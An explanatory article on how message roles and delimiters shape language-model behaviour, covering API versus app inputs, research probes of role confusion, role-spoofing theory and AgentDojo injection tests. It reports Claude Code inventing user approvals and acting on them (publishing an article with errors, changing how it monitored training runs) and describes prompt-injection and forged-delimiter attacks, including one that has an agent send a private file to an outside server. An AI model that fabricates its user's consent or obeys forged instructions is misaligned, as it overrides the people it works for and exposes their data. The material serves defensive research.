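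To keep Claude from ending its turn early, Anthropic recommends sending the tool result alone. Sending the same request again doesn't help, but as a last resort a developer can add a new user message such as "Please continue". This is practical advice rather than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that Claude uses the pattern of earlier turns, as well as the current message's markers, to decide whether its turn is over. A developer can therefore make a model stop early without changing its training or the question.

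### What the chat app adds

The Claude app puts a system prompt before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the core text and updates it from time to time, but Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these updates don't apply to the API. An API caller who sends no system prompt therefore gets the model without the app's instructions.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the system prompt dated 9 November 2026. The prompt starts with facts about Anthropic's products and about events since the model's training. It then sets rules on topics such as weapons, child safety, medicine doses for children, political questions and users in distress. It also gives many instructions about style, such as to keep answers short, ask no more than one question at a time and avoid the word "genuinely". If Claude seems more talkative through the API, the absence of these instructions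 may be the reason.

A person can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so the prompt includes a warning to Claude Opus 5 that earlier assistant messages may name a different model as their author and may still be accurate. The app also redirects some questions for Claude Fable to Opus 5 as a safety measure, so Opus 5 may answer people who selected Fable. The assistant turns in one conversation can therefore come from several models under the same role.

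The user turn can also contain text from more than one source. Anthropic sometimes adds reminders, for example when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In long conversations, it appends a reminder to the person's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. A user can type text in similar tags and claim it comes from Anthropic. In the prompt, Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user turn, especially if the text encourages Claude to act against its values. Anthropic also states there that it never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions.

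Claude has to judge these reminders by their content, since genuine and forged ones arrive in the same role. The rule makes forgery less useful, because a forged reminder can at most make Claude more careful. Mid-conversation system messages, which the API already offers, could separate Anthropic's text from the user's more clearly.

The app can also add personal information. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the app say that memory, which carries information from one conversation to another, is on by default for Free, Pro and Max subscribers and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. The model may therefore receive different inputs from two people who type the same question.

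### What a coding tool adds

A coding tool lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. After a person types one request, the model might call dozens of tools before it answers. The Claude API gives tool results the role "user", so most user messages in such a session come from programs.

The harness may add other text that the person didn't write, such as its own system prompt, a project's instruction file or a notice that a background task has finished. It may also remove text, including past reasoning. The person sees the harness's display of the session, which may not show what role each piece of text had in the request.

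### The same question through each interface

Anthropic's API guide uses the example question "What is Latin for ant? (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera, (C) Formicidae". The table shows what the model would receive if someone asked this question in each of four settings. The API entries come from Anthropic's examples, and the others show the typical arrangement.

| Part of the input | API | Claude app | Coding tool | Open-weight model |
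|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | "Answer with only the letter of the correct option." | Anthropic's system prompt, tool descriptions and any memories | the harness's system prompt, tool descriptions and project instructions | any text, or nothing |
| User turn | the question | the question, sometimes followed by a reminder from Anthropic | the question, and later tool results | the question, with any markers or none |
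| Start of the answer | empty, or "The answer is (" on Claude 4.5 and earlier | empty | empty | any text |
| What comes back | text, stop reason and token counts | text | text and a display of the model's actions | every token, including the one that ends the turn |

Even the two API versions differ. Claude Opus 4.5, given the prefill, received 42 tokens and returned one, the letter C, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the system prompt, received 60 tokens and returned 32 because it reasoned before giving the same letter. Anthropic tells developers to check in code that the second model's answer is A, B or C. The prefill and a one-token limit left the first model little chance to write anything else.

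In the app, the question would follow a prompt of several thousand words. An older version for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also published, first identifies the assistant as Claude and gives the current date, and ends with the statement that Claude "is now being connected with a person." Through the API, the model gets no such statement unless the caller writes one, and the next message may well come from a program.

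### Comparing a model's answers through its API and its app

These differences in input can change a model's behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that in safety tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app than through the API without a system prompt, both for single requests and for longer conversations. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in the app's prompt. A safety score measured in one setting therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other, even though the weights are the same.

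The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes Anthropic's pilot tests of a model operating graphical programs. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only use, and concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when the model operates such programs. Results from plain text conversations may therefore not carry over to other interfaces, but the tasks changed along with the interface, so this isn't a comparison of an API and an app.

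Anyone who puts the same questions to an API and an app has to consider several other possible causes of a difference:

- **Model version.** The app may redirect a question to another model. According to the prompt for Opus 5, the safeguards on Claude Fable do this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a test made up of sensitive questions could trigger them far more often.
- **System prompt.** Anthropic changes the prompts of models it has already released. For example, Willison (2025) noted that it added a passage about rude users to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November 2025. The prompt also differs between models. Willison (2026) compared the texts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found several changes, so a comparison of those two models in the app is also a comparison of two prompts.
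- **Search and memory.** An app that looks up an answer, or recalls the user's profession, has information that a bare API call lacks.
- **Sampling and reasoning.** The app sets the temperature and the amount of reasoning, and its settings may differ from the API's defaults.

A researcher could separate some of these causes by comparing three conditions: the API without a system prompt, the API with the app's published prompt, and a new conversation in the app with search and memory off. A difference between the first two would come from the prompt, and a difference between the second and third would come from something else the app does.

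The test would also need many answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model refuses a type of request 50% of the time through one interface and 60% through another. A researcher would need nearly 400 answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a user asks an app and an API the same question once and gets two different answers, that is very little evidence that the interfaces affect the model's behavior.

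### Reports that Claude Code answered its own questions

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code wrote messages to itself and treated them as coming from the programmer using it. In the first, Dwyer asked for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst errors. Claude listed them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that he had written the message.

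In the second case, Claude had found only some of the flight prices Dwyer wanted and asked whether to search again. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that "I'll check Skyscanner manually" for the missing routes. Dwyer usually ran his coding tools with their permission checks switched off, so they could act on an invented approval without his confirmation.

He collected more cases three months later in *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026). In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an Nvidia AI chip, and later claimed the user had given the instruction. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and then treated its own question as approval.

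The LessWrong thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Two users had Claude Code repeatedly check on training runs without supervision. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them.

A commenter in the thread posted an excerpt from a session with Opus 4.6 in late March. Claude asked whether to commit some changes and update the project's instruction file. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished its experiment, followed by the line "Yes, please commit" and a detailed agreement to the update. The user interrupted and said they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed that the message wasn't theirs and said it had changed nothing.

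#### Two explanations

Dwyer first blamed the harness, suggesting that Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain why Claude so confidently attributed them to him. If so, the fault was an ordinary programming error, and the model did not confuse the roles, because the messages arrived in a user turn.

Alternatively, the model may have written a user's message inside its own turn and then treated it as the user's. If so, the harness may have worked correctly, and the error was role confusion. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the model had lost track of the delimiters. Another suggested that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages, though a model can write them without such training.

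A log of the exact requests and responses could distinguish between these explanations. Each API request contains the conversation so far, so the log would show which role the disputed sentence had at every step.

| Explanation | Where the sentence first appears in the log | Its role in the next request |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled the model's text | in a response from the model, as reasoning or ordinary text | user |
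| The model wrote a user message in its own turn | in a response from the model | assistant |
| The harness sent text from another source, such as a second agent | in a request, with no earlier response in that conversation containing it | user |

The stop reasons would help too. If Claude asks "Want me to re-run for the missing routes?" and stops there, the response ends with `end_turn`. If the invented reply follows in the same response, the model never ended its turn after the question. It might then call a tool, and the only stop reason would be `tool_use`.

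A log on the user's computer wouldn't always show why a model treated an assistant message as the user's. Anthropic's server turns the messages into tokens, and a fault at that stage could put an assistant message between user markers. The log would show the correct role whether this happened or the model misread a correctly marked message. Only the token sequence on the server could distinguish the two.

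#### What the reports suggest

Without such logs, the evidence is indirect, but several details favour the second explanation. One is the word "Human:", the user label from Anthropic's older text format. A migration guide from Anthropic shows that the current API stores the role in a separate field, so a harness that mislabelled a message would not need to write "Human:" in front of it. A model that had learned to continue transcripts might well write it.

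The excerpt from March supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code displayed the invented approval with the same symbol as Claude's own messages and the user's real reply with a different one, so the harness seems not to have recorded the approval as user input. But the notice about the background agent also had the same symbol as Claude's messages, so the symbol doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

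Dwyer became less certain after his second article reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Readers reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and a fault in Claude Code couldn't explain those. Some linked the problem to conversations that had almost filled the context window. The reports may not all have the same cause, because different faults could look the same to users.

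Claude insisted that Dwyer had written the message, but this is weak evidence for either explanation. Claude would be expected to say so if the message had arrived in a user turn, but it might have said so even if it hadn't. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 judged authorship largely by wording, and "Please deploy" is worded like a user's message. Claude's later admission in the March case is also weak evidence, because the user had just said they didn't type the message.

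A commenter in the thread suggested that the monitoring loops might be prone to this because they resemble an attack by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. The attack made a chat model repeat a word hundreds of times until it began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. A model that repeatedly checks the same training run also produces repetitive text. Nobody in the thread tested the comparison, and it doesn't fit Dwyer's cases, which came from ordinary tasks.

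A more serious worry is that invented messages could give a model permission for what it was already inclined to do. One commenter gave the example of a model that imagines a user telling it to skip a test, which would remove the conflict between obeying the user and cheating on the task. The known cases don't establish such a motive. Claude invented permission to publish an article, but it also invented a request to stop searching for flights. Ordinary prediction could explain both, since each is a plausible thing for a user to say at that point.

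Whatever the cause, a harness can limit the damage by checking its own records instead of relying on the model's account. The web fetch tool in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted harness, already does something similar. It accepts an address only if it has appeared in certain places, such as the text of a user message or a search result, and rejects one that appears only in Claude's own output. A harness could apply the same rule to approvals and publish an article only if the request appears in a stored user message. That would stop a model that invented the approval in its own turn, but it wouldn't help if the harness had stored the message under the wrong role.

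#### How common the problem is

These reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how often, because nobody has counted the sessions in which it didn't happen. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. He also suggested that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "Yes, go on" before a harmless step would probably go unnoticed, so the true number of cases could be much higher than the number reported. But a popular article attracts reports from a very large number of users, so even a rare fault would produce many examples.

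To estimate how often a model invents the user's reply, an investigator would need a large set of complete sessions, chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong. They could search for assistant messages that ask a question and then answer it in the user's voice. Some organisations may already have suitable data, because Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers retrieve transcripts of their Claude Code sessions. Transcripts would be enough to count the invented replies, but the investigator would also need the requests sent to the model to find the cause.

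## What a model's activations show about who it takes to be speaking

Logs and token sequences record which role the software gave each message, but not how the model interpreted it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses the activations at each token, which researchers can examine in open-weight models, to estimate which role four such models assign to each piece of text. It concludes that the models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, even when the role delimiters contradict it.

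### How a role probe works

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities. A role probe has a separate set of weights for each role:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

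Here h is the activation at one token, w_r and b_r are the weights and offset that the probe learned for role r, and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probabilities Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and so on, and use "CoTness" for the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. A CoTness of 85% means the probe gives an 85% probability that the token is inside a reasoning block. The probe is too simple to do much computation itself, so if it identifies roles accurately, the activations must already contain that information in an accessible form.

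A probe trained on real chats would be hard to interpret. User messages have user markers, but they also sound like user messages, with questions and requests. Reasoning likewise has its own markers and style. The probe could learn to detect the style rather than the effect of the markers and still score well on other real chats.

Ye and colleagues therefore used web text unrelated to chat. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, placing each copy between the markers for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. This gave 1,250 sequences with about 1.28 million tokens. Because the five copies contain the same words, the probe can tell them apart only by how the markers change the words' activations. The researchers excluded the markers' own activations. They also kept the passages at matching positions, since some formats would otherwise always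 put the answer later than the reasoning.

### The same conversation with different markers

The researchers first tested the probes on a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran it through the model with the correct markers, then with no markers, and finally with everything, including the model's reasoning and answers, in a single user message. The table shows each kind of text's average probe score for its original role, measured at the model's middle layer.

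| Text | Score | Correct markers | No markers | Everything marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| the user's messages | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| the model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column shows that the probes work on a real conversation, although they weren't trained on any. The other two columns are more surprising, because the probes had learned only the effect of markers, yet removing the markers hardly changed the scores. When all the text was in a user message, the reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%.

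Ye and colleagues infer that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" with a single internal feature, and that style affects this feature more than the marking does.

They then tested four models on 200 real conversations, keeping the users' messages and having each model write its own answers. To imitate a prompt injection in a tool's output, they put each conversation between tool markers. These are the scores for the users' messages:

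| Model | Userness, user markers | Toolness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the third column stayed above 75% in every model. It would have been close to zero if the markers alone had determined the score. The tool markers did lower Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, and in the three models where Toolness started above zero, they multiplied it by about three to five.

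The tool markers had even less effect on the models' own answers, which kept an Assistantness between 85% and 98%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 4.5 tells its own text from inserted text mainly by the wording. But Assistantness doesn't measure authorship, because the probe learned the effect of the assistant's markers on web text that no assistant wrote. The experiment also didn't include other models' answers for comparison.

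On their project page, Ye and colleagues also attribute to role confusion the cases where Claude invented user messages and then obeyed them. Outside researchers can't check this because they can't run a probe on Claude's activations.

### How the scores relate to behaviour

A probe score matters more if it predicts what the model will do. Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They placed the same command in 212 templates, some of which stated whose message it was, and measured the Userness of the command's own tokens before the model began to respond.

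Across 1,000 trials, attack success rose almost steadily with Userness. The agent sent the file in 2% of the trials in the lowest band of Userness and in 70% of those in the highest.

Userness still predicted an attack's success in a regression that accounted for the role each template claimed, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. In this model, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The researchers accounted for the claimed role because templates that attribute the command to the user might make better attacks and raise Userness only as a side effect.

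In the same study, attacks using text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Rewriting the text without the style of that reasoning cut the success rate to 10%.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used the activations to measure how system-like each prompt appeared, and compared 2,000 injection attempts per model with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. They reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

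| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Successful attacks stood out more on both models. This supports a link between role scores and behaviour, though Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory, and it measures Systemness, whereas the agent trials measured Userness. A score based on how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task was more closely related to success, reaching 0.949 for successful attacks on Qwen3.6 and 0.887 on Gemma 4. Role scores are therefore one of several internal signs that an attack is likely to work.

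### Whether style really overrides the markers

Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their measurements support the weaker claim that style affects this score more than markers do.

As a simplified example, suppose a probe distinguishes only two roles, user and tool. It subtracts its total for "tool" from its total for "user" and converts the result, d, into a Userness of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose also that tool markers lower d by 3 and wording typical of a user raises it by 5. On neutral text, where d would otherwise be 0, the markers reduce Userness from 50% to about 5%. On user-like text, they reduce d from 5 to 2, but Userness only falls from 99% to 88%. That 88% could make it look as if the markers had failed, even though the activations contain the same information about them in both cases. Ye and colleagues'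 plots across the layers show something similar, with markers only weakly offsetting the effect of style.

The rest of the model can also use information that the probe misses. A probe trained on neutral text finds a direction in the activations that separates the roles in that text, but other parts of the model may read the markers from a different direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) finds that models track speakers using both content and structure, including control tokens. The paper also uses role probes to detect attacks.

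It is also possible that the shared feature represents the expected kind of text rather than the supposed speaker. A model has to represent what kind of text it is continuing. Reasoning markers and passages that already sound like reasoning both make reasoning-like words more likely to follow, and the probe may be detecting that expectation. If a user pastes an old reasoning trace into a message and asks for comments, a high CoTness would be appropriate, provided the model also keeps track of who sent the message.

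Each sequence used to train the probes had one passage between one set of markers, but a conversation has several messages with different roles. Markers might affect activations differently after several changes of speaker. Ye and colleagues required their probes to identify roles in real conversations before using them. But style and markers agree in a correctly marked conversation, so a probe that responded only to style there would also pass. A better check would be to put neutral web text into several consecutive messages with different roles and see whether the probes' scores change at each boundary.

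### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

Researchers often use steering to test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. They add a vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. An outside replication of the study, posted on LessWrong as *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, used this method with the directions the role probes had found.

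Charles Ye replied that the analysis broadly matched the team's findings. He described the probe directions as "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature, rather than the vector that controls it. The team's early steering results had looked good but proved unreliable. He wrote that the paper's causal claim is that role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed, which could be true even if the probes don't find the direction responsible.

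Ye supports that claim with a method from economics. When researchers can't control a cause directly, they look for something that changes it and affects the outcome in no other way. In the agent trials, that was the template around the command. Userness and success rose together, and success can't have caused Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with the real role markers, respond to a false claim about the speaker and influence whether the model complies. He argues that anything with all these properties is either the role itself or part of it.

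The argument's weak point is its assumption that a template affects compliance only through the perceived role. A template might also make the command easier to notice on a long page, or make it look more like a request that needs action. The regression accounts for the role a template indicates, but not for these effects. Ye could reply that looking like a request is part of what it means to be a user message. That would save the argument, but the experiment would then show that the model treats the command as something to act on, which isn't quite the same as taking the user to be its author.

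Ye concedes that the evidence from imitated reasoning is harder to defend, because rewriting a text changes many things at once. The paper reports that success rose from 9% in the lowest band of CoTness to 90% in the highest, but it pools original and rewritten texts. According to Ye, CoTness did not usefully predict success among texts of the same style. Much of the trend may therefore reflect the difference between original and rewritten texts.

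Other attempts at steering have had more success. Another LessWrong post, *steering role confusion*, extends the paper and an earlier replication by Owain Mogford, and reports that changing the model's role representations changes whether it complies with injections. It also says that nobody has yet isolated a clean vector for reasoning style. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports an intervention on Qwen-2.5-7B that lowered the attack success rate. The intervention kept 96.1% of its effect after the researchers removed the information identifying the channel the text came through.

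Even successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction, because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also change the model's output, as *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out. A model can also represent a danger without acting on it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues (2026) of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had received an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that didn't protect against it.

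### Signs of whose instruction a model will follow

A model that obeys the wrong message may have misidentified the message's role, or it may have identified the role correctly and ignored its priority. Ye and colleagues favour the first explanation, including for conflicts between system and user messages. In gpt-oss-20b, they found that text near the start of the input had a Systemness close to 100% even without markers, and that the score fell further into the text. A correctly marked system message starting at token 100 scored only about 5%. They conclude that the model recognises system text mostly by its position. The score could also be low because a probe trained on single passages works poorly on a system message in the middle of a conversation.

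In a further test with 160 conflicting prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system message and the user. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. The models followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the system message gave one instruction and the user gave the other, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

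As a control, the researchers put both instructions into one user message. Compared with this control, putting an instruction in the system message made gpt-oss-20b follow it about 20 percentage points more often and Gemma-4-31B about 45 points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so role delimiters must affect what these models do, including gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

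Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict which of the conflicting instructions a model would follow, rather than the role of a token. At the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B had written anything, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97%. But some instructions nearly always win, and a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how the prompt worded them and which one was in the system message reached 80%. Using activations added 17 percentage points.

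The best results for two other models were similar, at 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b, but they came from tokens the models had already generated. Qwen's best result came from the last token of its answer, so the probe may have been detecting what the model had just done. The probes for these two models also transferred poorly between types of conflict. When trained on one type and tested on another, they averaged 50% accuracy for Qwen and 56% for gpt-oss-20b, where 50% is chance. The probes seem to have learned signs specific to each type of instruction more than a general sign of whether the system or the user is winning.

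Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the most useful for steering a model's behaviour. They trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' directions and added the result to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. This raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%, and caused refusals and repetition.

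Some of the improvement was superficial. In one example, the system message asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past, but the steered model wrote in the future tense. The checking program counted this as following the system message. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. The researchers tried steering on only one model, and none of their conflicts involved safety.

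Llama-3.1-8B's activations thus contain a sign that the model will follow the user over the system message, but this sign doesn't show whether the model recognises the system message as one. Running role probes on the same prompts would help. If the system message scored high on Systemness and the model still followed the user, the model would be recognising the message but not obeying it. A low score would support Ye and colleagues' explanation, as long as the probe worked on neutral text in the same position.

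*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) applied a similar method to agents whose prompts contained two conflicting skills (files of instructions for particular tasks). On three models, the researchers couldn't show that a probe predicted which skill the agent would follow in an unfamiliar pair better than always guessing the one listed first. They tested only 16 such pairs, which may have been too few to detect a real advantage.

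## What misleads a model about who said what

A model can work out who is speaking without relying on style. If the server splits typed markers into ordinary tokens, every reserved token in the input comes from the chat template or the model itself. The model could then always find the right role by reading the role name after the latest reserved token that opens a message. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a tiny language model could follow this rule, and investigate why large ones don't. They focus on role spoofing, a kind of prompt injection in which text inside a tool result impersonates the user.

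### How two layers can find the role

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes tokens in layers. In each layer, attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and those with the highest scores contribute most. The construction in the proof uses two layers to find the role of the message the model is answering:

1. In the first layer, each position takes in information about the token just before it. The word "tool" in a role header therefore carries a sign that an opening marker came first, while the same word in the middle of a sentence doesn't.
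2. In the second layer, the position where the model is about to write attends to the latest "user" or "tool" that carries this sign.

Leaving out a term for content, the second-layer score of position j is:

score_j = κj + β(n_j + r_j + ηf_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", r_j is 1 if a genuine opening marker comes directly before it, and f_j is 1 if a forged one does. Each is 0 otherwise. The weight κ favours later positions, and the much larger weight β favours role names in headers. The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a forged marker counts.

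Suppose κ is 1 and β is 200. A tool result has its genuine role name at position 40, and its text contains a forged user header with the role name at position 60. The genuine name scores 40 + 400 = 440. If η is 0, the forged name scores 60 + 200 = 260, and the model correctly reads the role as "tool". If η is 1, the forged name scores 60 + 400 = 460, and the model reads the role as "user".

Edelman and colleagues prove that with suitable weights and η = 0, the model finds the right role in every conversation up to a fixed length, whatever an attacker writes in the messages.

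### Why training may not produce this rule

With different weights, the same two layers can infer the role from content alone. Each token then counts as evidence:

ℓ(x) = ln(P_user(x) / P_tool(x))

P_user(x) and P_tool(x) are the token's frequencies in user messages and tool results. If "please" is four times as common in user messages, it adds about 1.4 (ln 4) in favour of the user. If a curly bracket is eight times as common in tool results, it adds about 2.1 (ln 8) in favour of the tool. The average of these values over enough tokens will usually point to the right role.

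In ordinary training conversations, user messages sound like user messages and no text imitates a marker. A model can therefore identify the speaker by reading the content, accepting any marker, or accepting only genuine markers, and get almost the same answers. Training can't separate the last two methods because, without a forged marker, f_j in the formula is always 0. This means η doesn't affect the model's activations or loss, so training doesn't push it down.

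Edelman and colleagues conclude that role spoofing is a failure to generalise beyond the training data. A model can identify roles almost perfectly in training and still fail when an attacker makes the role cues disagree. The proof shows that a small transformer can implement any of the candidate rules for identifying roles, but it doesn't establish which one training will produce.

### Asking models who sent a message

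To find out which cues current models use, the researchers gave them finished conversations and asked about a short snippet that occurred only once. The question was whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the true role, in two kinds of conversation:

- **Misleading content.** The researchers took several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation and put their text into a single message, without the markers between them. They then asked about a passage from the middle, which originally had a different role.
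- **Forged structure.** They filled the messages with random web text, so the content gave no clue to the sender, and surrounded part of a message with forged delimiters.

Different cues misled different models. Forged structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with forged structure. Style evidently doesn't outweigh the markers in every model, although Ye and colleagues had concluded from their probes that it outweighs them.

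Overall, models that resisted one cue seemed more vulnerable to the other. The researchers warn against relying on this pattern, because the results changed with the wording of the question. The two error rates also aren't directly comparable. The rate for forged structure is closer to a worst case, because the researchers tried several marker styles on each model and reported the most effective one.

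In a separate check on two open-weight models, the models' answers about authorship matched how they acted, although such answers might not always reflect behaviour. The models misattributed part of a tool result only when it contained an attack that had also changed what they did.

### A toy training run

Edelman and colleagues then trained very small transformers from scratch to see how reliance on each cue develops. In their artificial language, the tokens in user messages and tool results come from two different distributions. The tokens in the model's replies also come from two distributions, one for answering a user and one for answering a tool. The model therefore has to identify the previous message's role to predict its own reply correctly.

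Training had three stages:

1. Pretraining lasted 500 steps. In 90% of the documents, nothing separated the messages. The rest had role names and markers made of ordinary tokens, much as web pages contain some transcripts.
2. Instruction tuning lasted 200 steps and used reserved tokens around every message. Only the model's own messages counted in the loss.
3. Adversarial training lasted 400 steps. Half of the documents included messages with the wrong role's content, followed by the reply that suited the true role.

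After pretraining, the researchers used forged markers only in the tests. A content attack put user-like text into a tool result, or tool-like text into a user turn. A structure attack inserted a forged header but kept the original kind of content. A full attack combined both.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After training against content attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | almost always right | usually right |
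| Content attack | usually wrong | usually right |
| Structure attack | usually right | usually wrong |
| Full attack | usually wrong | still usually wrong, with a slight improvement |

Attention patterns, averaged over 64 training runs, suggest why forged role markers can still mislead a model after adversarial training. After instruction tuning, the model attended mostly to nearby content. After adversarial training, it attended to the latest role name at the start of a message, whether the marker before that name was genuine or forged. Training against content attacks had taught it to use structure but had not penalised it for accepting forged markers. Three-layer models gave similar results.

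The outcome probably depends on the pretraining data. The same markers, made of ordinary tokens, appeared in a tenth of the pretraining documents and in the attacks, so the model had already learned that they separate speakers. Including those documents was reasonable, because real models are also pretrained on many labelled transcripts. Pretraining a model without them would show how much of the vulnerability they cause.

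### A check on a full-sized model

The researchers repeated part of this with Qwen3.5-27B, using the question about who sent a message. They fine-tuned one copy against content attacks and another against forged delimiters, then tested both on attack styles and task types they had left out of training. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained against content attacks | Trained against forged delimiters |
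|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Content attacks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forgeries of Qwen's own delimiters | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forgeries in six other styles | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked very well against unfamiliar attacks of the same kind. The copy trained against forged delimiters rejected forgeries of Qwen's own format, even though its training included none. But it remained completely vulnerable to content attacks, and the copy trained against content attacks still accepted every forgery in Qwen's format.

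This confirms that protection against one cue transfers poorly to the other. It doesn't confirm the other half of the toy result, in which training against content attacks made structure attacks more effective, because the original Qwen model already failed every structure test and couldn't score any lower. The experiment also didn't include a copy trained on both kinds of attack, which is what a developer would probably try first.

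### How often agents obey a forged user

An attack that combines both cues should be harder to resist than one that uses either alone. Edelman and colleagues tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as email while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. They inserted a fake continuation of the conversation into a tool result to make it look as if the user had made a second request.

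In the control, the genuine user made the same request after the agent finished its first task. The last column shows the rate for forged requests divided by the rate for genuine ones.

| Model | Followed the forged user | Followed the genuine user | Forged rate as a share of genuine rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
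| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The control matters because Claude Opus 5, which carried out fewer of the attacker's requests than Claude Sonnet 5, also refused most of these requests when they came from the real user. Many AgentDojo attacks ask for something plainly dangerous, such as forwarding a security code, which a model can refuse no matter who asks. Opus 5 followed forged and genuine requests at about the same rate, so its refusals aren't evidence that it detected the forgery. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. Sonnet 5 treated forged and genuine requests differently more often, although it obeyed more forged requests in total.

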